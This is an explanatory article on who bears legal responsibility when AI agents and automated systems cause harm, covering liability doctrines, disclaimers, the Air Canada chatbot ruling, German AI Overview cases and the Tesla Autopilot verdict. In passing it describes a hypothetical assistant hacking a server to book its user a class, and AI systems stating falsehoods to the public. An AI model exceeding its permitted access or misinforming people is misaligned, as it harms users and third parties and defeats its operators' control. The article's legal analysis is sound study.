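# Who answers for what an AI agent does: disclaimers, responsibility and liability

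## The parties, the legal routes and the kinds of disclaimer

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions (payments, code changes, messages, bookings) towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human approval. In most agents now in use, a large language model chooses the steps and ordinary software tools carry them out. When an agent causes a loss, no court can make the agent itself pay. Whoever suffered the loss bears it unless the law requires one of the people or companies behind the system to pay. Many of those companies publish disclaimers, which are statements that limit what they will answer for. Lawyers, legislators and philosophers disagree about how much effect disclaimers should have when mistakes are serious, and about how the people who build an agent, run it and give it tasks should share the cost.

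### A payment to the wrong supplier

Suppose a building's owner hires a property manager to arrange repairs and pay for them out of the owner's money. The manager subscribes to a bookkeeping service, which runs an AI agent that reads invoices and pays them. The manager tells the agent to pay the month's bills. Two roofing companies have almost the same name, and the agent sends $100,000 to the wrong one, which spends the money and goes out of business. The company that did the work still expects payment, so the owner is $100,000 short.

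The *developer* trains the model or builds the agent product; here it is an AI company that sells the bookkeeping service access to a model. The *deployer*, here the bookkeeping service, puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The *user*, here the property manager, gives the agent its task. A *third party* is someone the agent harms who agreed to nothing; here it is the owner, who has never dealt with the bookkeeping service. One company may hold several of these roles, and there can be other roles too. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists seven kinds of participant, including the firms that supply the tools an agent calls.

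None of these parties sees the whole system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses, while the user knows the job in detail but may never hear of the weaknesses. The deployer, often a smaller and less technical firm than the developer, adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs. (The European Union's AI Act calls the developer the "provider", and its "deployer" is what Reed and most people would call the user.) Victims also differ in how much say they had in the use of AI. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in the treatment. The building's owner is in the same position as the patient.

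The mistaken payment is serious because it is large and nobody can reverse it. A high-risk setting is one where a wrong action can seriously harm health, money, data, liberty or security, or cannot be undone. The same agent would not be in a high-risk setting if it were sorting receipts into folders. The EU's AI Act uses "high-risk" more narrowly, for a legal category of systems subject to special duties, so an agent can be high-risk in the broader sense without belonging to that category. An amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

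### Who caused it, who must explain it, who must pay

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused something, who has to explain it or who has to pay for it, and people arguing about responsibility often misunderstand each other because they are asking different questions.

The harm had several causes: the agent picked the payee, the service let it pay a new account without a check, the manager asked for everything at once, and the owner had supplied an outdated list of suppliers. But someone can cause a harm without deserving blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a careful scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of toxin, killing her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her.

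A party's duty to explain what an agent did usually comes from its role. The bookkeeping service set the agent's permissions and holds its logs, so it is the party that can tell the owner what happened. It may owe that explanation even if it owes no money, whereas an insurer pays without having to explain anything. A 2026 overview in Solicitors Journal quotes guidance from Hong Kong's banking regulator that bank boards remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions. The overview cautions that accountability to a regulator may not determine who is liable.

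Liability is the duty to pay, and an AI agent cannot bear it, whether the agent accepts or denies responsibility. Liability presupposes legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An agent lacks that status and has no assets of its own, even if it can move other people's. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to American tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. An AI system cannot be a defendant, bear legally relevant fault or compensate a victim, so a court has to trace its actions to a person or company. Some of the study's mock jurors blamed the system anyway, then shifted that blame to the people nearby.

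### The responsibility gap

If the agent cannot answer for the payment, perhaps nobody can. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the classic argument for this conclusion. It starts from the premise that a person can justly be held responsible only for what she controls. To have control, she must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the result by switching it on. If the machine does not work as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw.

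A machine that learns while it operates upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer used a sound learning method but could not have predicted this wait. The lift improves by trial and error, so it will inevitably make some errors. Nobody had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible, and Matthias expected this gap in responsibility to widen because society will not give such machines up. An agent can raise the same worry even if it does not retrain itself while working. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, so the user cannot know in advance what it will do.

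The main reply rejects the premise about control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. A company that deploys a learning system knowing roughly what can go wrong is in the same position. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences.

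The size of that remainder depends on what one has to foresee. The lawyers whom IMDA convened pointed out that under negligence law, one generally has to foresee only the type of harm, not how it comes about. A firm that doesn't foresee its trading agent stealing from other users' accounts can still foresee the agent losing people money. Under that test, the invoice case leaves hardly any gap, because paying the wrong account is the most obvious mistake a payment agent can make. The group also worked through a much harder hypothetical, in which a general-purpose assistant hacks a server to book its user a class.

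Often several people are responsible for a harm, and it is hard to say how much each is to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, with nearly 200 deaths, after a crewman left the doors open and nobody checked them. The designers had also given the captain no warning lights. The invoice case raises the same problem.

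*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people "fatalists" if they think the gap cannot be resolved and "deflationists" if they think existing institutions can deal with it. Liability law is the obvious candidate for such an institution, partly because it can make someone cover a loss without blaming them. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which weakens the argument, because even a real moral gap does not settle who should pay.

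### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The owner would have to show that the bookkeeping service owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused a loss of a foreseeable type. Letting an agent send $100,000 to an account it has never paid before, with no human check, looks careless. Negligence would be harder to prove, because the service holds the evidence and nobody has yet settled what reasonable care with an agent requires.

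Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. The English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine, established that a landowner who brings something dangerous onto the land is liable for the damage if it escapes, even if the landowner was careful. Makers of defective products face a similar rule in many countries. Some of IMDA's lawyers objected that strict liability for agents would treat companies that test thoroughly the same as companies that do not. Others answered that the thorough companies also knew they were releasing something unpredictable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Most American victims would then have to prove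 negligence.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong. In the standard example, which Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* also uses, an employer pays for an employee's negligence without having been careless itself. An AI agent can't simply be treated as an employee under this rule, because the rule requires somebody else to have committed a wrong, and an agent without legal personality cannot commit one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics that published a non-binding statement on English law in July 2026, found the doctrine hard to apply directly to AI systems, as Solicitors Journal reports. The doctrine still covers the people involved, so if a clerk in the manager's office carelessly approves the payment, the manager may have to pay for the clerk's mistake.

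### Dividing the $100,000

Suppose a court hears the owner's claim and finds the owner 10% at fault for the outdated list, the deployer 50% for the missing check and the user 40% for the hasty instruction. (This example assumes that the developer did nothing wrong and sets aside courts' frequent reluctance to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence.) Under the method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the court first subtracts the owner's 10% share, which leaves $90,000 to collect.

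Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant, who can then claim the other's share back. If both defendants are solvent, each ends up paying its own share under either rule. If one has no money, the victim bears the loss of that share under several liability, but the other defendant bears it under joint and several liability.

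| Rule | Both defendants can pay | The user is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Deployer pays $50,000, user pays $40,000, victim bears $10,000 | Deployer pays $50,000, victim bears $50,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Victim may collect $90,000 from either; after they settle up, deployer has paid $50,000 and user $40,000; victim bears $10,000 | Deployer pays $90,000, victim bears $10,000 |

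These rules vary among American states. In states that keep the old rule of contributory negligence, the owner collects nothing because 10% of the fault is the owner's. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. There the deployer, with 50%, owes $50,000, but with the user bankrupt, one more percentage point would raise that to $90,000.

Companies can change how they split a loss by agreeing to an indemnity, a contract promise to cover another party's legal losses. If the manager promised to indemnify the bookkeeping service for anything the agent does, the service could pay the owner $90,000 and then claim all of it from the manager, but it would collect only what the manager could pay. Under the ordinary rule, the service could claim back only $40,000.

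### Three statements that share a name

People use the word "disclaimer" for at least three things. A *warning* comes before the agent acts and gives the hearer something to do: "This agent can confuse suppliers with similar names; confirm any new account before it pays." A *report* comes afterwards and states what the agent did and on whose authority. For example, it might state that the agent paid a certain account at 21:14, on the manager's instruction to clear all bills and under a permission the service had set, and that no human approved the payee. A *denial of liability* concerns only money: "We accept no liability for payments the agent makes."

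Of the three, only the warning can prevent the loss. It can also help the company that gives it, since a warning is one way to show reasonable care. Even Matthias allowed, in a footnote, that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers in the manual. A user who ignores a good warning may have to bear part of any resulting loss. The UK taskforce, in a passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, says ignoring an AI system's warnings might be an example of contributory negligence, which in English law reduces the other side's liability but never eliminates it. A warning's usefulness depends largely on how specific it is. IMDA's lawyers found it difficult to say what the maker of a general-purpose agent should warn about, beyond the fact that agents can act unpredictably, which is too general to be much use.

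A report cannot prevent the payment, but the bank may be able to stop it if the report is prompt. The report also shows the owner whom to pursue. It should be based on logs, because the agent's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence. The model generates that account as text, and it may not match the process that led to the action.

Companies tend to combine these statements. In IMDA's hypothetical, the terms of use for a personal-assistant agent state that users remain responsible for its actions and that some of those actions may be unexpected. The statement about responsibility is an attempt to make users pay for harm the agent causes, while the one about unexpected actions is a vague warning.

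Whether a disclaimer works depends first on who accepted the terms. Under the doctrine of privity, a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. If the bookkeeping service's terms make the user responsible for every payment, the manager, who agreed to them, may have no claim against the service. The owner, who did not agree to them, can still sue. IMDA's lawyers thought the terms could affect even such a claim, because a company's refusal to assume responsibility could bear on whether it owed a duty of care, or on how far the duty went. They also worried that if every company in a chain disclaims responsibility, the end user will bear the whole risk. Legislatures have put some limits on disclaimers, even between contracting parties, through general statutes such as Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and, more recently, through AI-specific laws in California and Colorado.

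## Air Canada and Google: operators that disowned their systems' statements

Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal, and Google told a German court, that it was not responsible for false statements its automated system had made to the public. Both companies lost. Neither system was fully an agent, because each only answered questions, but an agent's operator could make the same arguments. Both companies argued that the system's words were not their own and that users could have found the correct information with a click. Google also argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes.

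### A refund that the airline's rules did not allow

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about these fares and kept a screenshot of its answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes that answer. The chatbot said customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to a page stating that the reduced rate could not be claimed after travel.

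Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 in total and applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. They still could not agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

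The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which English law also recognises in some form. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading and that he had reasonably relied on it. The airline owed him a duty of care because he was its customer.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The case's best-known phrase, "separate legal entity", comes from the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was one and was responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot, though interactive, is still part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything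 on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chat window.

The defence is weak even if the chatbot was a separate legal person. Air Canada's employees are separate legal persons, and the airline is still vicariously liable for what they carelessly tell customers. The airline would also have had to show that the chatbot was not working for it, which is hard to argue about a chatbot on the airline's own site. California has since barred a similar defence by statute.

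The airline's better argument was that the correct rule was on its website, on a page that the chatbot's wrong answer linked to. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page, titled "Bereavement travel", was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which was accurate. Rivers's reasoning seems right despite the link, because people expect a link to give them more detail, and few would open one to check whether the sentence around it is false.

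Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but this defence failed because the airline never put the relevant part in evidence. The case therefore did not settle whether a clearly worded term about chatbot errors would defeat a claim by a customer who had agreed to it.

The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the tribunal calculated the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges.

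### A scam warning about the wrong company

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays above its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It accused the company of luring customers into subscription traps and changing its name to avoid recognition, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. Six days later another search produced an overview with new accusations, including that the company billed customers for services after phone calls they could not remember. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about another business and did not mention the publisher.

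The publisher and its subsidiary, which the first overview also named, complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still brought up a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, Munich's regional court granted most of the interim injunction the two publishers had requested (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The injunction forbids Google from repeating the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court awarded no damages because the publishers had asked only for an order to stop.

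Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains the distinction that decided the case. Under German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages is an "indirect interferer" and has to act only after someone notifies it of a manifest infringement. Whoever makes the statement is a "direct interferer" and doesn't have that protection. The victim doesn't have to prove fault to get an injunction against either. Google argued that it was an indirect interferer because it merely displayed third parties' information automatically.

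The court disagreed because the overview did more than list results. It answered the query, arranged the accusations under its own headings and gave advice. Most importantly, it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other business. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court treated the overview as Google's own statement.

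The judges also worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a person harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have no remedy. The court closed this responsibility gap by asking who offered and controlled the system, not whether anyone at Google could have foreseen that particular sentence.

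At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could check an overview by following its links, and generally knew that they had to because AI-generated information should not be trusted blindly. The court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true, but said that a speaker does not escape liability for a false statement just because further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. If a front page makes a complete statement, that statement has to be right even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made a complete statement, and it did not indicate that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

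Two weeks earlier, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm had rejected the same argument from a cosmetic clinic, which said consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The clinic's chatbot had wrongly described its two directors as specialists in plastic surgery. The judges answered that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a chatbot's statements as to fixed text.

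Google's position was, if anything, weaker because no human had written the overview. Some of the accusations counted as opinions, which German law protects strongly, but the Munich court gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because these opinions came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. By the time of the judgment the overviews had changed, and new ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. That did not end the case, because Google could not rule out that the old text would come back and had not signed a binding undertaking to prevent it.

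Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. It considers the ruling wrong and says most overviews are accurate, but concedes that some miss context or misread web content, according to Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), a Russian report based on Reuters. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet.

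### A customer and two bystanders

Moffatt believed the chatbot and spent money because of it. If the chatbot had told customers to confirm refund rules on the fares page before booking, Moffatt might have done so and lost nothing. A customer who ignored that warning would have found it harder to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

The publishers had not relied on the system's statements. Like the building's owner in the invoice example, they were third parties, so no disclaimer that Google addressed to its users could bind them. A prominent warning might have reduced the damage by leading some readers to doubt the accusations, but it would not have enabled the publishers to do anything beyond complaining, which they had already done.

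The cases also differed in who bore the losses. Air Canada paid for its chatbot's mistake. Google has to stop repeating the accusations and pay 80% of the court costs, but this doesn't compensate the publishers for any business they lost in the meantime. For that they would have to bring a separate claim for damages, and German law would normally require them to prove fault.

Neither company blamed a supplier. Air Canada was the deployer, and the decision does not mention who built the chatbot. Google was both developer and deployer. The Hamm clinic had hired an outside firm to build and train its chatbot but was still held responsible for the chatbot's false answers.

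### Would operators withdraw useful tools?

Google's lawyers told the Munich court that this kind of liability would make it impossible to use AI in search. They offered no evidence, and the court gave the argument no weight. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, makes a more moderate argument. It warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could greatly increase the provider's exposure and encourage overly restrictive moderation. Such moderation is more plausible than a complete withdrawal of AI from search. Google could avoid many such cases by showing no overview whenever a search combines a company's name with the word "scam", but people would then lose accurate warnings as well as false ones.

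The Munich court's reasoning only partly answers this concern. Earlier judgments had excused search engines from checking everything they list because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The court found that AI Overviews are not necessary in that way, since the links already let people find what they need. That is a good reason not to extend the exemption to AI Overviews, but liability could still do harm, because they can be useful without being necessary.

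Neither decision made the operator liable for every error. Moffatt had to prove Air Canada's carelessness, his own reasonable reliance and a loss. The Munich court refused to prohibit the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

The repairs were also modest. Air Canada had already said it would update its chatbot. The Hamm clinic switched its chatbot off after the complaint, then had it reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that blocks the word for "specialist". Because this was so easy, the court concluded that the clinic could have done it before launch. Google's task is harder because it cannot list in advance every company that an overview might describe wrongly, but it can compare an overview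 with the pages behind it once somebody complains. The Munich court thought Google's duty might be limited to cases where it had received a complaint, but did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not checked. In Grünecker's view, this duty to check may matter more to search companies than the finding that the overviews are their own content.

Some operators may still withdraw a tool because its errors cost more than it earns. Without liability, people like the publishers would bear those costs instead.

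### How far the two rulings reach

According to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, the Canadian tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000. Its decisions do not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. The tribunal rejected the "separate entity" defence, but nobody had argued it properly. The airline did not explain its main argument, produce its contract or describe how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish that a language model was involved.

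The Munich judgment is much more thorough, but it is a preliminary order from a court of first instance. In preliminary proceedings the parties need only make their facts credible, not fully prove them. The publishers showed by sworn statement that they had no connection with the other business, and Google offered nothing specific against it.

Four days later, another German court took a different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company sued over AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court dismissed the company's trademark and unfair-competition claims. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees the summaries as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own, so Google did not need a disclaimer to distance itself from them.

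SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that the two judgments are not necessarily contradictory. The Berlin summaries largely stayed within what the search results contained, while the Munich overviews added false claims. The question under trademark law is also narrower, namely whether Google used the perfume names in its own commercial communication. These differences account for the different outcomes, but the courts still disagree about how much control Google has over the text. The Munich judges attributed the text to Google because only Google can influence the algorithms. The Berlin judges found that Google has no decisive influence on what a summary contains, because that depends on what others have published.

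The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, may settle some of this. The Hamm ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Vetrugno, who also counts rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg on the same side, concludes that any company which puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That conclusion is premature, given the Berlin decision and the challenge to the Munich one.

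Both cases were about statements, and the Munich court's reasoning would extend to an agent's actions better than Rivers's would. Rivers held Air Canada responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, a reason that is of little use when an agent acts on another company's systems. The Munich court's reason was that Google offers the system and controls its algorithms, which would apply wherever the agent acts.

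## Tesla Autopilot: warnings to the driver and a jury's division of fault

Tesla had a stronger defence than Air Canada and Google, which tried to disown what their systems had told people. Before a car using its Autopilot system killed someone, Tesla had told the driver to watch the road, and he had agreed that this was his job. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned percentages of fault to the driver, who was supposed to supervise the system, and to the company that made it. Companies that sell software agents also rely on human supervision when they ask users to review what an agent does. Autopilot steers and brakes a car, but the parties' roles match those in a case about a software agent. Tesla was the developer and decided where the system would run, the driver was the user, and the victims were third parties.

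### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, a trip of about 100 miles. Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane and, on that type of road, limiting its speed to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode Autopilot's speed limit but left the automatic steering on. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, he was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight. He dropped the phone and reached down to find it.

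The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car's sensors detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car neither warned McGee about them nor braked. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out these facts in her pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

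McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about eleven seconds at that speed, and that nothing had stopped him from braking. Angulo and Benavides's estate settled with him for an undisclosed sum and also sued Tesla.

### What Tesla told drivers

Autopilot is a "Level 2" system, an engineering category in which the driver must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla often told drivers this. Before McGee first used automatic steering, he had to turn it on from the touchscreen and accept its limits. Each time he used it after that, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla stated in the electronic manual that the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", and that ignoring the instructions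 could cause death. But Tesla let drivers activate it on two-lane county roads like this one.

The car also checked for hands on the wheel. Ignoring its audible warnings led to a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, reset the system and carried on. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

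Tesla's advertising conflicted with its warnings to drivers. A 2016 commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later found that Autopilot combined extensive control over the car with weak checks on the driver, and that its name was misleading.

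The evidence that this advertising confused people is weaker than the quotations suggest. No evidence showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, and he said those claims had not influenced his purchase. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. But McGee had probably watched online videos of people driving Teslas without their hands, and he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

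### Why the driver's admission did not clear Tesla

The plaintiffs sued under strict product liability, so they had to prove that the product was defective but not that Tesla was careless. In Florida a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot should not have operated on roads it was unsuited to, should have monitored drivers better and should have reacted to the obstacles it detected, and that its warnings were inadequate. Judge Bloom dismissed two further claims, for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025).

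In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding, holding the wheel and had his foot on the accelerator, so in Tesla's view he was driving the car and telling it to go. It added that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions. More than 70 models offered driver assistance, but only one, a hands-free Cadillac, restricted it to certain roads, and only four used cameras to check the driver's attention. A car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for things that weren't there, and the car behind might hit it.

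That is a good answer on braking, especially since Florida juries must judge a design by the technology of its time, but it doesn't address the strikeouts. Tesla already switched Autopilot off for inattentive drivers, so keeping it off for longer required no new technology. One of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

Tesla pointed out that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last twenty seconds before the crash, and that people drop phones in ordinary cars too. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have been using his phone in a car without Autopilot. Bloom replied that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility with certainty to get to trial. An injury can have several legal causes, and McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision was evidence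 that the design had contributed to his inattention.

Tesla also relied on its warnings. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous not to look at the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead that of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She concluded that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious, given the product's name and Tesla's statements about it. Whether McGee had seen the advertising did not matter on this point, because the test is whether the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person.

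Tesla also argued that McGee never read the manual. Under Florida law, an inadequate warning normally cannot be the cause of an injury if nobody read it. The law makes an exception when the manufacturer's own failing kept the user from reading the warning, and the claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on a touchscreen.

The dashboard warnings are harder to dismiss because McGee did not have to look for them. Tesla counted one audible and four visual alerts in the 75 seconds before the crash, but none concerned the junction or the parked car. About 66 seconds before impact, the car displayed a message that it would not brake while McGee was overriding its speed control. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, while he was looking at the floor.

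### The jury's numbers

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

| | Angulo | Benavides's estate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $70.0m | $59.0m | $129.0m |
| McGee's share (67%) | $46.9m | $39.5m | $86.4m |
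| Tesla's share (33%) | $23.1m | $19.5m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages, Tesla only | | | $200.0m |

Tesla therefore owed about $242.6 million, which the press rounded to $243 million. It had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share of the compensation, though it might have had to under joint and several liability. That share was $86 million, which few private drivers could pay. Unless McGee settled for close to that amount, Angulo and Benavides's family bore most of that loss themselves, although the punitive award, if it survives, would more than make up for it.

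The percentages are a poor guide to later cases. It is unclear from the verdict which of the alleged defects persuaded the jurors, or whether the warnings influenced them. Other Autopilot cases have ended differently. In the first trial over a fatal crash, the jury cleared Tesla in a case where the driver had been drinking before the crash. Many other cases never reached a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report.

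### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as did several business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

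The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that a company's conduct cannot meet that standard if the company followed industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and was less at fault than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, citing evidence that the system was state of the art.

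Tesla's supporters also say the punitive award is too large. It is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, and they argue that a Florida statute caps the ratio at three. That cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. If the appeals court accepted the foundation's view that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here, Tesla's total would be about $85 million.

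Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes this sympathy for Tesla as strange. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The finding is serious, but it concerns what Tesla did after the crash. According to Tesla, Bloom had already ruled at trial that the company's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages.

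### When "you remain responsible" is fair

McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, so it was reasonable to put most of the fault on him. But when a car does nearly everything correctly, watching the road for 100 miles, trip after trip, is much harder than watching it for eleven seconds. The chair of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, acknowledged that people become complacent when an automated system seems reliable. Every uneventful trip gave McGee another reason to think his attention was unnecessary.

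Telling users that they remain responsible is fair if an ordinary person can keep doing what the warning asks and the company doesn't encourage them to stop. If the company learns that users no longer follow the warning, it should change the design, because repeating the warning will probably not help. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not respond to the report, and says NHTSA ultimately rejected the recommendations.

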